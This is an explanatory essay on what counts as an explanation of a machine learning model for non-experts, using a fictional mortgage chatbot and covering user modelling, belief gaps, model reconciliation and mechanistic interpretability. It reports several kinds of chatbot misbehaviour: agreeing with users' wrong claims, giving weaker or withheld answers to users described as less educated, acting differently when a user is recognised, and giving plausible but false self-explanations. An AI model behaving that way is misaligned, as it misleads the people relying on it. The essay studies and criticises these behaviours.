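# What Counts as an Explanation of a Machine Learning Model for Non-Expert Users

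## What is being explained, and to whom

Explaining a machine learning model means telling someone why it produces the outputs it does. Engineers developed most of the techniques for this, largely for their own use in finding and fixing faults. But people with no training in machine learning now use models every day, and landlords, lenders and hospitals use them to make decisions about people who may never see the software. Researchers disagree about what would count as an explanation for these people. The disagreement is partly substantive and partly due to the words "model" and "explanation" each having several meanings.

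Suppose a woman buying her first home asks a chatbot about mortgages. Her questions are short and contain no technical terms. The chatbot infers that she is a beginner and simplifies its answers, giving fewer figures and exceptions. When she says that a variable interest rate always works out cheaper in the end, the chatbot agrees, although rising rates can make it more expensive. It keeps agreeing with her, and she eventually notices and asks why it answers her this way.

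The case is fictional, but researchers have found parts of it in real systems. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimated a user's education level, age, gender and socioeconomic status from the numbers inside an open chatbot model, LLaMa2Chat-13B. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with three newer open models and thirteen traits, including education and the apparent sophistication of the user's reasoning. They recovered the model's guess about the user, which may be wrong or stereotyped. On average across their conversations, the guess was a male, European, middle-income user, though with low confidence.

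Those models are small, but there is also some evidence for large commercial ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in its Transformer Circuits Thread that machine-written descriptions of Claude's internal numbers mention user traits such as gender. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can behave differently when they recognise the user as a particular AI researcher, although the effect varies by model and person.

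Simplifying is not in itself a fault. In the experiments of *ExPerT* (2026), people at every level of self-reported expertise were more satisfied with answers fitted to their level. Their self-rated expertise also rose and fell within a single session, so a guess that was right at the start of a conversation can be wrong by the end. A worse possibility is that the answers lose accuracy along with detail. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B on multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models did significantly worse when the biography described somebody with little education. The models are old now and the biographies were caricatures, as the researchers concede.

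The guess that the home buyer is a beginner may explain why the model's answers are simple, but it may have little to do with why the model agrees with the buyer. Researchers call this agreement sycophancy, and *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes the factual kind as a larger shift towards the user's belief than that belief justifies as evidence. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models exam questions along with a user's wrong opinion about the answer. On average, the models picked the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor changed that rate by no more than 4.4% in any one model.

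### Parameters, activations and directions

A trained model is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. LLaMa2Chat-13B has about 13 billion. During training, a program runs the calculation on one example after another, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The parameters normally stay fixed after training, so the home buyer and an experienced mortgage broker who open the same chatbot are using identical parameters.

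Different conversations produce different activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input. The network is made of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, every layer produces a list of 5,120 numbers for each word or fragment of a word.

Usually no single number in the list stands for "beginner". Researchers therefore treat the whole list as the coordinates of a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a point as lying more or less far along thousands of directions at once, many of which correspond to features that help the model predict. The standard illustration, which Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) give in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, uses the number lists for single words. Subtract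 "queen" from "king" and the result is close to "man" minus "woman". One arrow, v, then leads from male words to their female counterparts:

queen ≈ king + v

A "beginner" direction would work in the same way. Researchers could average the activations from many beginners' conversations, do the same for experts' conversations, and take the arrow from the experts' average to the beginners'. Chen and colleagues instead had a program learn their directions from labelled conversations. To score a new conversation for, say, "some schooling", the program multiplies each of the 5,120 activations by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers call such a program a probe. Steering means pushing the activations along a direction while the model runs. An internal representation is a pattern in the activations or parameters that carries information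 in this way.

Lee and colleagues list several concepts that models do not store as straight directions. The days of the week, for instance, lie on a circle. The result also depends on how the researcher defines the concept. One team they cite looked inside a model trained on the board game Othello for a direction separating black pieces from white, and got only 62 to 75% of the pieces right. When the team looked for "my piece" against "your piece" instead, accuracy rose to 99%, because the model had stored the information in those terms.

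Holmov and colleagues found a related problem with probes for user traits. When trained on conversations in which users stated a trait outright, the probes scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar conversations but only about 0.4 on natural ones. A user who says she is a beginner may produce different activations from one who only sounds like a beginner. This weakens the inference from Wang and colleagues' findings to the home buyer, because their users stated their level and she did not.

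### What "the model" refers to

When the home buyer asks why the chatbot agreed with her, a true answer could be about the model's parameters. Training left them in a state that favours agreement, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that the human ratings used in training reward it. A true answer could also be about the activations on this input, which are what the network computed between her remark on variable rates and its reply. Or it could be about how the model tends to behave across many conversations, where it agrees with mistaken users more often than not. "Model state" is a convenient name for any of these, as long as the speaker makes clear which one.

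In practice, a description of a model that is true in one sense may not be true in another. Wang and colleagues followed Llama 3.1 8B layer by layer as it processed the same question with and without a user's opinion. Without an opinion, the later layers came to favour the correct answer. With a wrong opinion before the question, they came to favour the user's answer, and the split appeared at around layers 16 to 19. The parameters were the same both times. It would be fair to tell the home buyer that the model can produce the right answer about variable rates, and also that nothing in its processing of her message settled on that answer, though she might well think the two statements contradict each other.

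"Model" has yet another meaning in this field: a person's mental model is what she believes about how a system works and what it will do. It can be badly incomplete. When Chen and colleagues showed 19 people the chatbot's running guesses about them, one said, "I never thought that the chatbot would have a model of you". Most of the participants came from science or technology and all had used chatbots before, so this kind of surprise is probably at least as common among the general public. People who cannot see inside a system make up folk theories about it, and the home buyer may already have one, perhaps that the chatbot agrees with her because she is right.

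Her question is also ambiguous in scope. She may want to know about one output, the reply on variable rates, or about the whole model, including whether it does this to everybody and on which subjects. An explanation of the one reply can be correct without answering the question about the model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found cases where a model answered a question correctly for some users and withheld the answer from others. No single user could have discovered that from her own conversation, even with a good explanation of it, because the pattern only appears when one compares users.

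### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the chatbot replies that it kept things simple and encouraging because she seemed new to the subject, and she finds this convincing. An explanation is plausible if it convinces its audience, the person or group who receives it, and faithful if it matches what the model actually computes. The chatbot's reply is plausible, but it is doubtful that it faithfully explains at least why the chatbot agreed with her, since her stated opinion alone may have been enough to cause that.

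*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' explanations of themselves are plausible by default, because training favours text that people find convincing. Chen and colleagues gave the unreliability of such explanations as a reason to look at the model's activations rather than just asking the chatbot. A convincing explanation can still be true, though. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), explanations that another language model rated as more plausible also tended to score higher on a measure of faithfulness, though the sample was small.

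Anyone can find out whether an explanation convinces people by asking them, but faithfulness is harder to check because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore measure faithfulness through proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. Non-experts are in a weaker position than researchers because they can judge an explanation only by its wording.

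Computer scientists often use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and those who distinguish them disagree on how they differ. Broniatowski (2021) proposed one distinction in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8367), a report for NIST, the US standards agency. In his account, an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, while an interpretation conveys what the output means for a person's purposes. His example is the "check engine" light in a car. The explanation is that the car's computer detected an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic.

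He applies the same distinction to medicine. A model estimates a 5 to 10% chance that a patient's infection is bacterial and recommends that the doctor not prescribe antibiotics. The explanation lists the symptoms, the model's weight for each, and the sum. The interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could cause side effects, and would add to drug resistance.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whom Broniatowski cites, uses "interpretable" and "explainable" differently. She calls a model interpretable if its builders constrained it from the start to be useful to someone or to fit what people know of the subject. She calls a model explainable if it is a black box and someone has built a second model afterwards to account for it. In Broniatowski's usage, the home buyer mostly needs an interpretation, and explanations are mainly for technical staff. People don't make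 this distinction in ordinary speech, and the American credit regulation he quotes doesn't make it either. The regulation requires a lender to give the main reasons for refusing credit and to describe accurately the factors it actually considered, so the explanation must be both useful to the applicant and true to the process.

### Who the non-experts are

Here, a non-expert user is someone who uses a model or is affected by it and has no training in machine learning, though she may be an expert in something else. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) objected to sorting people by job or on a single scale from novice to expert. The "end users" of a diagnostic model, for example, may include both a physician, who knows medicine, and her patient, who knows what his symptoms have been like. Suresh and colleagues instead describe people by three types of knowledge,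 each of which can occur in three contexts.

| Context | Formal knowledge | Instrumental knowledge | Personal knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Mathematics of training | Use of standard toolkits | Tricks of the trade |
| Subject of the data | Medical theory, case law | Use of medical devices, document search | Memories of similar events |
| Wider setting | Theories of society, such as how lending discrimination works | Use of virtual assistants and recommendation systems | Values, attitudes, lived experience |

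The physician has strong knowledge across the middle row and may have none in the top row, but some of what she knows still carries over. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews with medical staff who, because they had worked with other clinical technology, already understood that a model's output would not be perfect and could suggest cases to test it on.

The framework describes people's needs separately, at three levels. The most general level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. The next has seven nearer objectives, such as deciding what to do with an output, justifying a decision to somebody else, finding out how one's own data is used, and contesting a decision. For example, the physician may have to justify a treatment to the patient, and the patient may want to contest it. The most specific level has five concrete tasks, which include judging whether one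 prediction is reliable and learning the model's general strengths and limits. Different groups can also share a need. Debugging, for example, can involve the people who live with a model's errors as well as engineers, because those people are often the first to notice the errors.

Suresh and colleagues applied the scheme to 58 papers and found that it could consistently describe the people those papers discussed. This result supports the scheme's coverage more than any particular design of explanation. The scheme makes the home buyer easier to classify. She has used virtual assistants and knows her own finances, but she does not know the theory behind mortgages or machine learning. Her immediate task is to judge whether she can rely on what the chatbot told her about variable rates.

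There are four main views of what she should get. The first is that an explanation closes the belief gap, the difference between her mental model and the model state. Researchers in automated planning call a formal version of this "model reconciliation". The second is that an explanation is a true account of the mechanism that produced the replies. The third is that it answers the question she actually has, in a form she can act on, for instance by checking the claim about variable rates with a broker. The fourth is that explaining the model means letting her question and change it herself, for instance by switching "beginner" to "expert" and seeing which answers change.

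## Explanation as closing the gap between belief and model

Suppose a developer tells the home buyer and a researcher that the chatbot tends to adopt whatever opinion a user has stated. The home buyer thought it agreed with her because she was right, so she now has reason to doubt everything it has confirmed for her. The researcher learns nothing, because he has measured this tendency for years. Both heard the same true sentence, so the difference comes from what they believed beforehand, not from the sentence's truth or level of detail.

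This is the best argument for judging an explanation by how it changes its audience's beliefs. The developer could instead describe every layer of the network correctly and leave the home buyer as confident in the chatbot's agreement as before, but it would be odd to say he had explained the agreement to her. This standard is also practical, because researchers can ask a person what she expects a model to do, explain something, ask again, and compare both answers with what the model does.

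### Relieving a surprise

In 1988 the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors illustrated the point with the example of a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer. Someone who knows that asbestos is dangerous but knows little about Mr Johansson needs to hear that he worked in asbestos manufacturing for many years. A close friend who already knows about the job needs to hear the example's statistic, that 70% of people who work with asbestos develop lung cancer. Someone who knows neither fact needs both.

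Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, a paper that first appeared in 1997, set out the definition behind this example. A person asks for an explanation of something she knows but did not expect. She already gives the fact a probability of 1, and nothing she hears can raise that. Gärdenfors therefore removes the fact from her beliefs, keeps as many of her other beliefs as possible, and asks how likely she would then have thought it. Write E for the fact, X for the proposed explanation, Pr for her present probabilities and Pr⁻ for her probabilities once E is removed. X explains E to her if

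Pr⁻(E | X) > Pr⁻(E) and Pr(X) < 1

X explains E to a user if X would have made E less surprising to her and she does not already know X. For example, if David has flu, the news that he played with Sara, who also has it, explains his flu to anyone who had not heard that news.

Gärdenfors measured the power of an explanation by how much it raises the probability of E, the fact being explained. Chajewska and Halpern preferred the ratio of E's probability after the explanation to its probability before. Raising the probability from 0.500001 to 0.51 adds as much as raising it from 0.000001 to 0.01, but the ratios are about 1.02 and 10,000, and only the second case would strike anyone as an explanation.

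They also found that the definition counts too many things as explanations. "David has flu and the coin landed heads" counts as an explanation of David's flu, and a maximally powerful one, because the flu is certain given that sentence. Adding irrelevant facts to a good explanation doesn't make it worse under the definition. It also rates a rare disease and a common one as equally good explanations of a symptom if each makes the symptom equally likely. And because a symptom raises the probability of a disease, the definition lets the symptom explain the disease, though no one would accept "because he has the symptom" as the reason David fell ill.

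That reply would be fine if the question were why the doctor believes David is ill. Chajewska and Halpern considered this difference between explaining a fact and explaining a belief critical, and it applies to chatbots too. If the developer tells the home buyer that the chatbot also agreed with forty other mistaken users, she has good evidence that it is prone to agreeing, but she still does not know why.

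Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, kept the dependence on what a person knows but replaced the rise in probability with causation. They define an explanation as something the person is unsure of that, if true, would be an actual cause of the fact in every situation she considers possible. A flagpole's height can therefore explain the length of its shadow, but not the reverse. Under their definition, a cause is not always an explanation. If a forest burns down only because two arsonists each dropped a match, each arsonist is a cause, but the explanation has to name both, because naming one would leave people asking who the other was. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) extends this work and still makes explanation depend on what the person knows.

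### Adding beliefs and overturning them

Chajewska and Halpern assumed, for simplicity, that the system and its user know the same things. They called the assumption unrealistic, and it removes the difference in knowledge that makes explaining hard. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, allowed the explainer and the recipient to have different beliefs. In their example, Mary shares a house with Bob and Tom, and the floor is wet because rain came through a hole in the roof overnight. Bob knows about the hole but slept in a windowless room, so Mary tells him that it rained. Tom came home in the rain after a trip and doesn't know about the hole, so she tells him about it.

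Their definition depends on the listener's beliefs and how she revises them. A statement explains a fact to her if, after she revises her beliefs to include the statement, she believes the fact and her beliefs are consistent. They also define a weaker kind of explanation, which only requires that she stop ruling the fact out.

Revising beliefs is different from adding to them, because a person who revises can give a belief up. In older logical accounts, the explainer adds a statement to what a person believes and checks whether the fact follows, so nothing could explain a fact that her present beliefs contradict. The home buyer believes that the chatbot agrees with her only when she is right. As long as she keeps that belief, no extra information will lead her to conclude that it agreed and she was wrong. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (Dominik and Drechsler, 2026) describes a framework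 for technical systems that explain themselves, which makes the same distinction by using one symbol for an explanation that extends the listener's beliefs and another for one that overwrites some of them.

### Model reconciliation

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) turned the general idea into something a computer can calculate. The paper deals with automated planning, where a program searches for the most efficient sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Its example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives anywhere, or it may topple over. To carry a block across a room, Fetch picks it up, tucks its arm (which also lowers its torso), moves, and puts the block down. The person watching doesn't know that Fetch could topple, so she thinks tucking the arm is unnecessary.

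The method then works like this:

1. Write down the robot's model and the person's model of the robot in the same form, as lists of statements. The statements cover the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs.
2. Check whether the robot's plan is the cheapest one available according to the person's list. If it is, there is nothing to explain.
3. If it is not, try changes to her list, where every change must bring it closer to the robot's list.
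4. Find the smallest set of changes after which the robot's plan is the cheapest one by her list too, and tell her those.

For Fetch, it is enough to add to the human's model that moving requires a tucked arm. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still defines an explanation as an update to the human's model that makes the robot's best plan also the best plan in that model.

The smallest explanation can fail when the person learns more about the robot. She still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so if she later learns that Fetch must crouch before moving, she will expect a separate crouching step and the plan will look wrong to her again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation that no later correction can invalidate. Here it has two parts: tucking lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso.

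They tested the method on simulated people, whose models they created by deleting random parts of the robot's model. On four planetary rover problems, the two models differed in ten places, and one or two corrections were enough. On four block-stacking problems, two or three corrections out of ten were enough, but delivery problems needed four or five out of five. The search also takes much longer as the number of differences grows. One block-stacking problem took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

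A language model has no list of requirements and effects to show users, and people's beliefs about it are mostly a matter of degree. *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) uses probabilities instead of lists. Its agent calculates the distance between its model of itself and its estimate of the observer's model of it, then chooses the message it expects to reduce that distance most. In the user study, people guessed a robot's goal sooner when the robot announced its planned actions with the most informative first than when it announced them from first to last or from last to first. On average, the most informative actions were the ones that directly brought about the goal.

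### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. The home buyer thinks there is a 0.10 chance that the chatbot will agree with a user who is wrong, and the true figure is 0.60. She thinks there is a 0.50 chance that it simplifies its answers for someone like her, and the true figure is 0.80. The developer then explains that the chatbot tends to agree with opinions that users state. She raises her first estimate to 0.50 and does not change the second.

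| Question | Belief before | Belief after | True value | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it agree when the user is wrong? | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Does it simplify? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mean | | | | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The explanation has halved the mean gap. But the mean treats the two questions as equally important, and she may not. If she only wants to know whether she can rely on the chatbot's agreement, her gap has gone from 0.50 to 0.10, a fall of 80%. If she only wants to know whether she is getting the full picture on mortgages, it was 0.30 before and is 0.30 now, and the developer has explained nothing to her. In general, each question gets a weight w, and the weights add up to 1:

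gap = w₁ × |belief₁ − truth₁| + w₂ × |belief₂ − truth₂|

With a weight of 0.9 on agreement and 0.1 on simplifying, the gap falls from 0.48 to 0.12. The same explanation of the same model can score anywhere from 0 to 80%, depending on the weights.

An overreaction can also count as progress under this measure. Suppose the explanation alarms her and she decides that the chatbot always agrees with people who are wrong. Her estimate rises to 1.00, and her gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.40.

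A bigger worry is that the developer could close the gap on agreement completely by reading out the figure of 0.60, without giving any reason for it. A defender of the view can reply that the list of questions was too short. It should include questions such as what the chatbot would have said about variable rates if she had asked without giving her own opinion. Someone who knows only the overall rate can't answer that, while someone who understands that her stated opinion drew the agreement can. So how much understanding the measure captures depends on which questions the researcher asks, and researchers who have measured such gaps for real chatbots, in work discussed later, had to make this choice too. (The developer could also close the gap from the other side, by changing the model until it fits her belief.)

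### How people interpret an explanation

The arithmetic takes for granted that the explanation moved her from 0.10 to 0.50. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, tried to predict such movements. They propose that people start by assuming that an AI will judge things as they would themselves. When they see the AI's explanation, they compare it with the explanation that they would have given for each possible answer, and they shift towards the answer whose explanation matches best. For an image x, a label c and an explanation e, the theory is an application of Bayes' rule:

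P(c | e, x) ∝ p(e | c, x) × P(c | x)

The last term is the probability the person assigned, before seeing any explanation, to the AI choosing label c. The middle term is the probability that she would have given explanation e herself if she had chosen c. The researchers assume that this probability falls exponentially as the AI's explanation becomes less similar to hers, as psychologists have long assumed when describing how people generalise from one thing to another.

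In the experiment, an image-recognition network had labelled 89 pictures, and participants guessed which of two labels, one of them correct, it had chosen for each. Of the participants, 41 saw only the pictures, and 46 also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the network. Separate groups of 65 and 72 people outlined the parts they thought mattered for the correct label or the wrong one. The averages of these outlines served as a proxy for the explanations people would have given themselves. In one trial, the picture alone suggested that the network had answered "toaster", but the map led people to its actual answer, "quill".

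Without maps, participants expected the network to be right 73% of the time. It was right on only 30 of the 89 pictures, because the researchers had deliberately included many mistakes. The maps made participants' guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate on pictures that the network got wrong, and slightly less accurate on pictures that it got right. Overall, the guesses became 8 points more accurate, but the maps made them worse on 33 pictures.

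That overall gain depends heavily on how many of the pictures the network gets right. The estimates imply a loss of about 3 points when the network is right. If the effects stayed the same for a network that was right nine times out of ten, the maps would cause an overall loss of about 1 point (0.1 × 14 − 0.9 × 3). The loss is small and uncertain, but this rough calculation suggests that explanations of this kind help mainly where people's trust is misplaced.

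The theory's predictions closely matched people's answers from picture to picture, with a correlation of 0.86, though Yang and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. The predictions also start from the first group's actual answers, which account for part of the match. Still, the full theory predicted people's answers better than those starting beliefs alone, so it captured something about how the maps changed people's minds.

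The study was about pictures, and the researchers say that text needs further work. If the theory carries over to text, it gives a reason for the home buyer's low estimate of 0.10. She would not tell a friend that he was right about mortgages unless she thought so, and she expects the same of the chatbot. The theory also suggests why a friendly false explanation, such as "I agreed because your reasoning was sound", could leave her estimate unchanged, since she would have given the same explanation herself.

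### What the audience fills in

A true explanation can still produce a false belief, because people infer more than they are told. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) therefore judge an explanation successful if the AI behaviour a person sees later doesn't contradict the mental model she formed from it.

On one account, which draws on psychology, people understand behaviour as a story with several parts. Something in the situation gives the AI a certain internal representation, which affects what it does. Other causes may affect the outcome without passing through the representation, as when a hidden bump throws a self-driving car off the road. People also compare what happened with something that could have happened instead. If an explanation leaves out one of these parts, the audience fills it in and may get it wrong.

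Suppose a program classifies a cat as a carnivore, and its network detects long grass in the background as whiskers. An explanation method reports that the network detected whiskers. The report is correct about the internal representation but doesn't give its cause, so the viewer assumes the network detected the cat's whiskers. She will be surprised when it reacts the same way to a photograph with long grass and no whiskers. Jacovi and colleagues examined four common types of explanation method and found that each left out at least one part of the explanation. They analyzed what the methods communicate but did not test what people infer from them.

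The home buyer could make the same kind of mistake. If she saw that the chatbot had scored her as a beginner, she might think the reason was her question about variable rates, when it could have been the length of her sentences. She would then expect a short question on a subject she knows well to get an answer written for an expert.

Jacovi and colleagues do not treat a contradiction like this as a failure of the explanation. The person adjusts her mental model, looks at another case, and repeats this until the contradictions stop. This has a practical advantage over the gap calculation because nobody needs to know the true value in advance. But the test can only catch errors that show up in the cases the person happens to see. The home buyer's original theory, that the chatbot agrees with her because she is right, would pass as long as she never found out she was wrong about something.

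### When nobody knows what the audience believes

To close the gap, an explainer needs some idea of what the audience believes, and usually has very little. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot already has the person's model, in the same format as its own. Persiani and Hellström say that an agent generally cannot know which model an observer is using, so they assume one with the same structure as the agent's. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a follow-up with the same main title as the 2017 paper, notes that it is still a challenge to use even a good model of the user in a way that respects people's cognitive abilities and unspoken preferences.

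Shvo and colleagues show how a wrong guess about what the listener believes spoils an explanation. If Mary forgets that Bob knows about the hole in the roof, she tells him about both the hole and the rain, which is more than he needs. If she confuses him with Tom, she tells him only about the hole, and he still can't see why the floor is wet. If she thinks he already knows about the wet floor, she tells him nothing. A chatbot's guess that its user is a beginner doesn't solve this problem, because it concerns what the user knows about mortgages, while the explainer needs to know what the user believes about the chatbot.

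A system can also learn directly which explanations work, without modeling the user's beliefs. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, tried this with an animated warehouse robot that sometimes detoured to an inspection station. They recruited 45 people online, showed them the robot's movements along with various explanatory messages, and asked which steps seemed inexplicable. They dropped seven people who had found nothing odd before receiving any explanation. They used the other 38 people's answers to train a simple program to predict whether a person would find a given step odd after receiving particular messages. The program scored 0.935 out of 1 on answers held back from training. That score may overstate how well the program predicts, because if people found most steps unremarkable, always guessing "unremarkable" would also score well.

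The robot made the detour because it was carrying a fragile box, and fragile boxes need inspection. Under model reconciliation, the viewer lacked both facts and needed to be told both. The program gave only the rule about fragile boxes, because it predicted that people would infer that this box was fragile. That explanation is shorter than the smallest one the original method allows. It relies on the same habit of filling in missing information that worries Jacovi and colleagues, although people in the warehouse example happened to fill it in correctly.

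But the method needs earlier users who think like the new one, and Sreedharan and colleagues ensured this by giving everyone the same briefing and a short test. The public is more varied. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), some participants wanted an explanation only about themselves, because everyone's circumstances differ, while others preferred a comparison with people like them. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest sorting users into groups and learning a separate predictor for each, but the system would still have to work out which group a new user belongs to. Another option is to ask the user what she expects, which a chatbot can do more easily than a warehouse robot.

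### True beliefs for bad reasons

Suppose the developer tells the home buyer that the chatbot agrees with anyone who uses the word "always". This is false, but she believes him, and because she wrote that a variable rate always works out cheaper, she raises her estimate to 0.60. A false explanation and some luck have reduced her gap on that question to zero.

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must be true. Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the robot's own model, and they note that without this rule the robot could deceive people with explanations it knows to be untrue. Shvo and colleagues leave truthfulness out of their definition and treat it as one way in which some explanations are better than others. Under that definition, Mary could explain a wet floor to Bob by telling him that Tom had poured water over it, whether or not he had. Their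 truthfulness criterion itself requires only that the explainer believe what she says. Jacovi and colleagues consider correctness useful but not necessary, partly because people accept explanations from one another without a guarantee that they are correct. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not require the messages to be true, and they call its similarity to lying troubling.

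Defenders of the view can reply that a false explanation rarely keeps producing correct predictions by luck when the user is asked more questions. Asked what the chatbot would do with a mistaken message that doesn't contain "always", the home buyer would predict disagreement and would usually be wrong. A broad enough set of questions would therefore catch the false explanation. Asking more questions works less well against persuasion. A speaker might move her to the right figure on every question just by sounding confident, and could have moved her to the wrong ones in the same way. Her beliefs would be accurate, but she would have no way of noticing if a later version of the model made them false. An explanation therefore seems to need both to be true and to close the gap.

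True explanations can also mislead, and model reconciliation is especially prone to this because it stops as soon as the robot's choice makes sense to the person, even if her beliefs are still inaccurate. For example, the chatbot might truthfully say that it kept its answer short because she seemed new to the subject. The answer then makes sense to her and she stops asking, but her estimate of 0.10 for agreement doesn't change. For people deciding whether to rely on a model, the remaining gap between their beliefs and the model is a better measure of success than their satisfaction.

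### Which gaps matter

Nobody can correct every false belief that a person has about a system with billions of parameters, so someone has to choose which ones to correct. Chakraborti and colleagues weight every correction equally in their search, although they note that the weights could easily differ. They compare a minimal explanation to what a doctor tells a patient, which is less than she would tell another doctor. But minimality doesn't always determine which explanation to give. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that a plan can have several minimal explanations, and cites evidence that users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

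The choice can hide large errors in a user's beliefs. In the worked example, the developer could have explained only the simplifying and raised the home buyer's estimate to exactly 0.80. The mean gap would fall from 0.40 to 0.25, and he could report solid progress, but her belief about agreement, which might cost her money, would be as wrong as before. A company that sells a chatbot has an obvious reason to prefer explaining a harmless habit like simplifying.

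The home buyer has good reason to set the weights herself, since it is her mortgage and she knows what she is trying to decide, but she can only ask about gaps she suspects. In Shvo and colleagues' terms, the explainer may see a discrepancy that the audience doesn't, or the reverse. The home buyer would not have thought to ask whether models withhold answers from some users, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues found they did.

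A workable compromise might be for the user to say what she is trying to decide, and for someone who knows the model but doesn't sell it to work out which false beliefs could lead her to decide badly. Credit law already does part of this by requiring lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, whether or not the applicant knows what to ask. Jacovi and colleagues take a similar view on a related question, saying that it is up to society or regulators to decide how long one must search for contradictions before calling an explanation good enough.

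## Explanation as a true account of the mechanism

Suppose a lender's model rejects a man's loan application mainly because of his postcode, but the lender tells him his income was too low. He knows his income is modest, so the explanation satisfies him. He stops asking questions and starts looking for a better-paid job. But the explanation is false, and he is trying to fix the wrong thing.

Cases like this are the main reason for holding that an explanation is first of all a true description of how a model produced its output. The output has one causal history, no matter who asks about it. After a plane crash, investigators write a long report, and the airline may give the families a page in plain language. The page can leave out nearly everything in the report, but if it gives a different cause, it is wrong, however well the families understand it. On this view, the audience affects how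 someone presents an explanation but not whether it is one.

On this view, an explanation must describe how the model works, so giving users true beliefs about it is not enough. A developer who reports only how often the chatbot agrees with mistaken users has described what the model does but not how it does it, and has not yet explained anything.

There is also a practical argument for wanting to know the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that because a model can receive far more inputs than anyone could list, an account of behaviour alone must leave out many inputs or average over them, and is likely to fail on unfamiliar ones. In their example, an AI tells someone to buy a particular stock. Its record of good tips is some reason to believe it, but that person may want reasons that concern the business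 itself, especially if the AI could have aims of its own. The home buyer is in a similar position, because good answers in the past are weak evidence that the model based this one on facts about mortgages and not on her own opinion.

### Matching the steps as well as the answers

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the internals of trained networks to find out how they work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network that has learned a general method already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, because its internal computations are the reason for its outputs. They see the researcher's job as extracting that explanation.

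This gives them an exact meaning for faithfulness. An explanation E implies certain activations sᵢ at each layer i of the network, and the network's real activations there are xᵢ. E is "explanatorily faithful" over a set of inputs D to the extent that

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i, for the inputs in D

"Behavioural" faithfulness is weaker and only requires the explanation's outputs to match the model's. Suppose two pupils add up the numbers from 1 to 100. One adds them one at a time, the other multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result, and both get 5,050. A description of the first pupil's method would predict the second pupil's answer to every sum of this kind, but would be false about how he got it.

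Two different accounts of the home buyer's chatbot could also predict the same reply. Perhaps the chatbot works out the right answer about variable rates and replaces it with hers at the last moment. Or perhaps her opinion changes the processing midway, so that the right answer never becomes the most likely one. Researchers can tell these accounts apart with tools such as the logit lens and activation patching, which read or replace activations partway through the calculation. Wang and colleagues' layer-by-layer results favour the second account, at least for the small model they studied.

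### Four conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the network, whose output is a set of probabilities for the next word or fragment of a word. A chatbot is a larger system that also includes the program that picks a word from those probabilities, and it may include search tools or a second model. If the home buyer asks the same question twice and gets different answers, this may be because the program picks words partly at random, which is a fact about the system rather than the network. A model-level explanation would cover why the network gave both answers a fair probability.

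"Ontic" means that the explanation refers to things that exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's counterexample is a pen that fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. Each step causes the next, but there is no aether. Whether "the chatbot took you for a beginner" is ontic depends on whether something in the network represents the user as a beginner. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three tests for this from Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the trait, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to alter the activations so that the model wrongly treats another input as having the trait. Recovering a user's education level with a probe shows only that the activations pass the first test.

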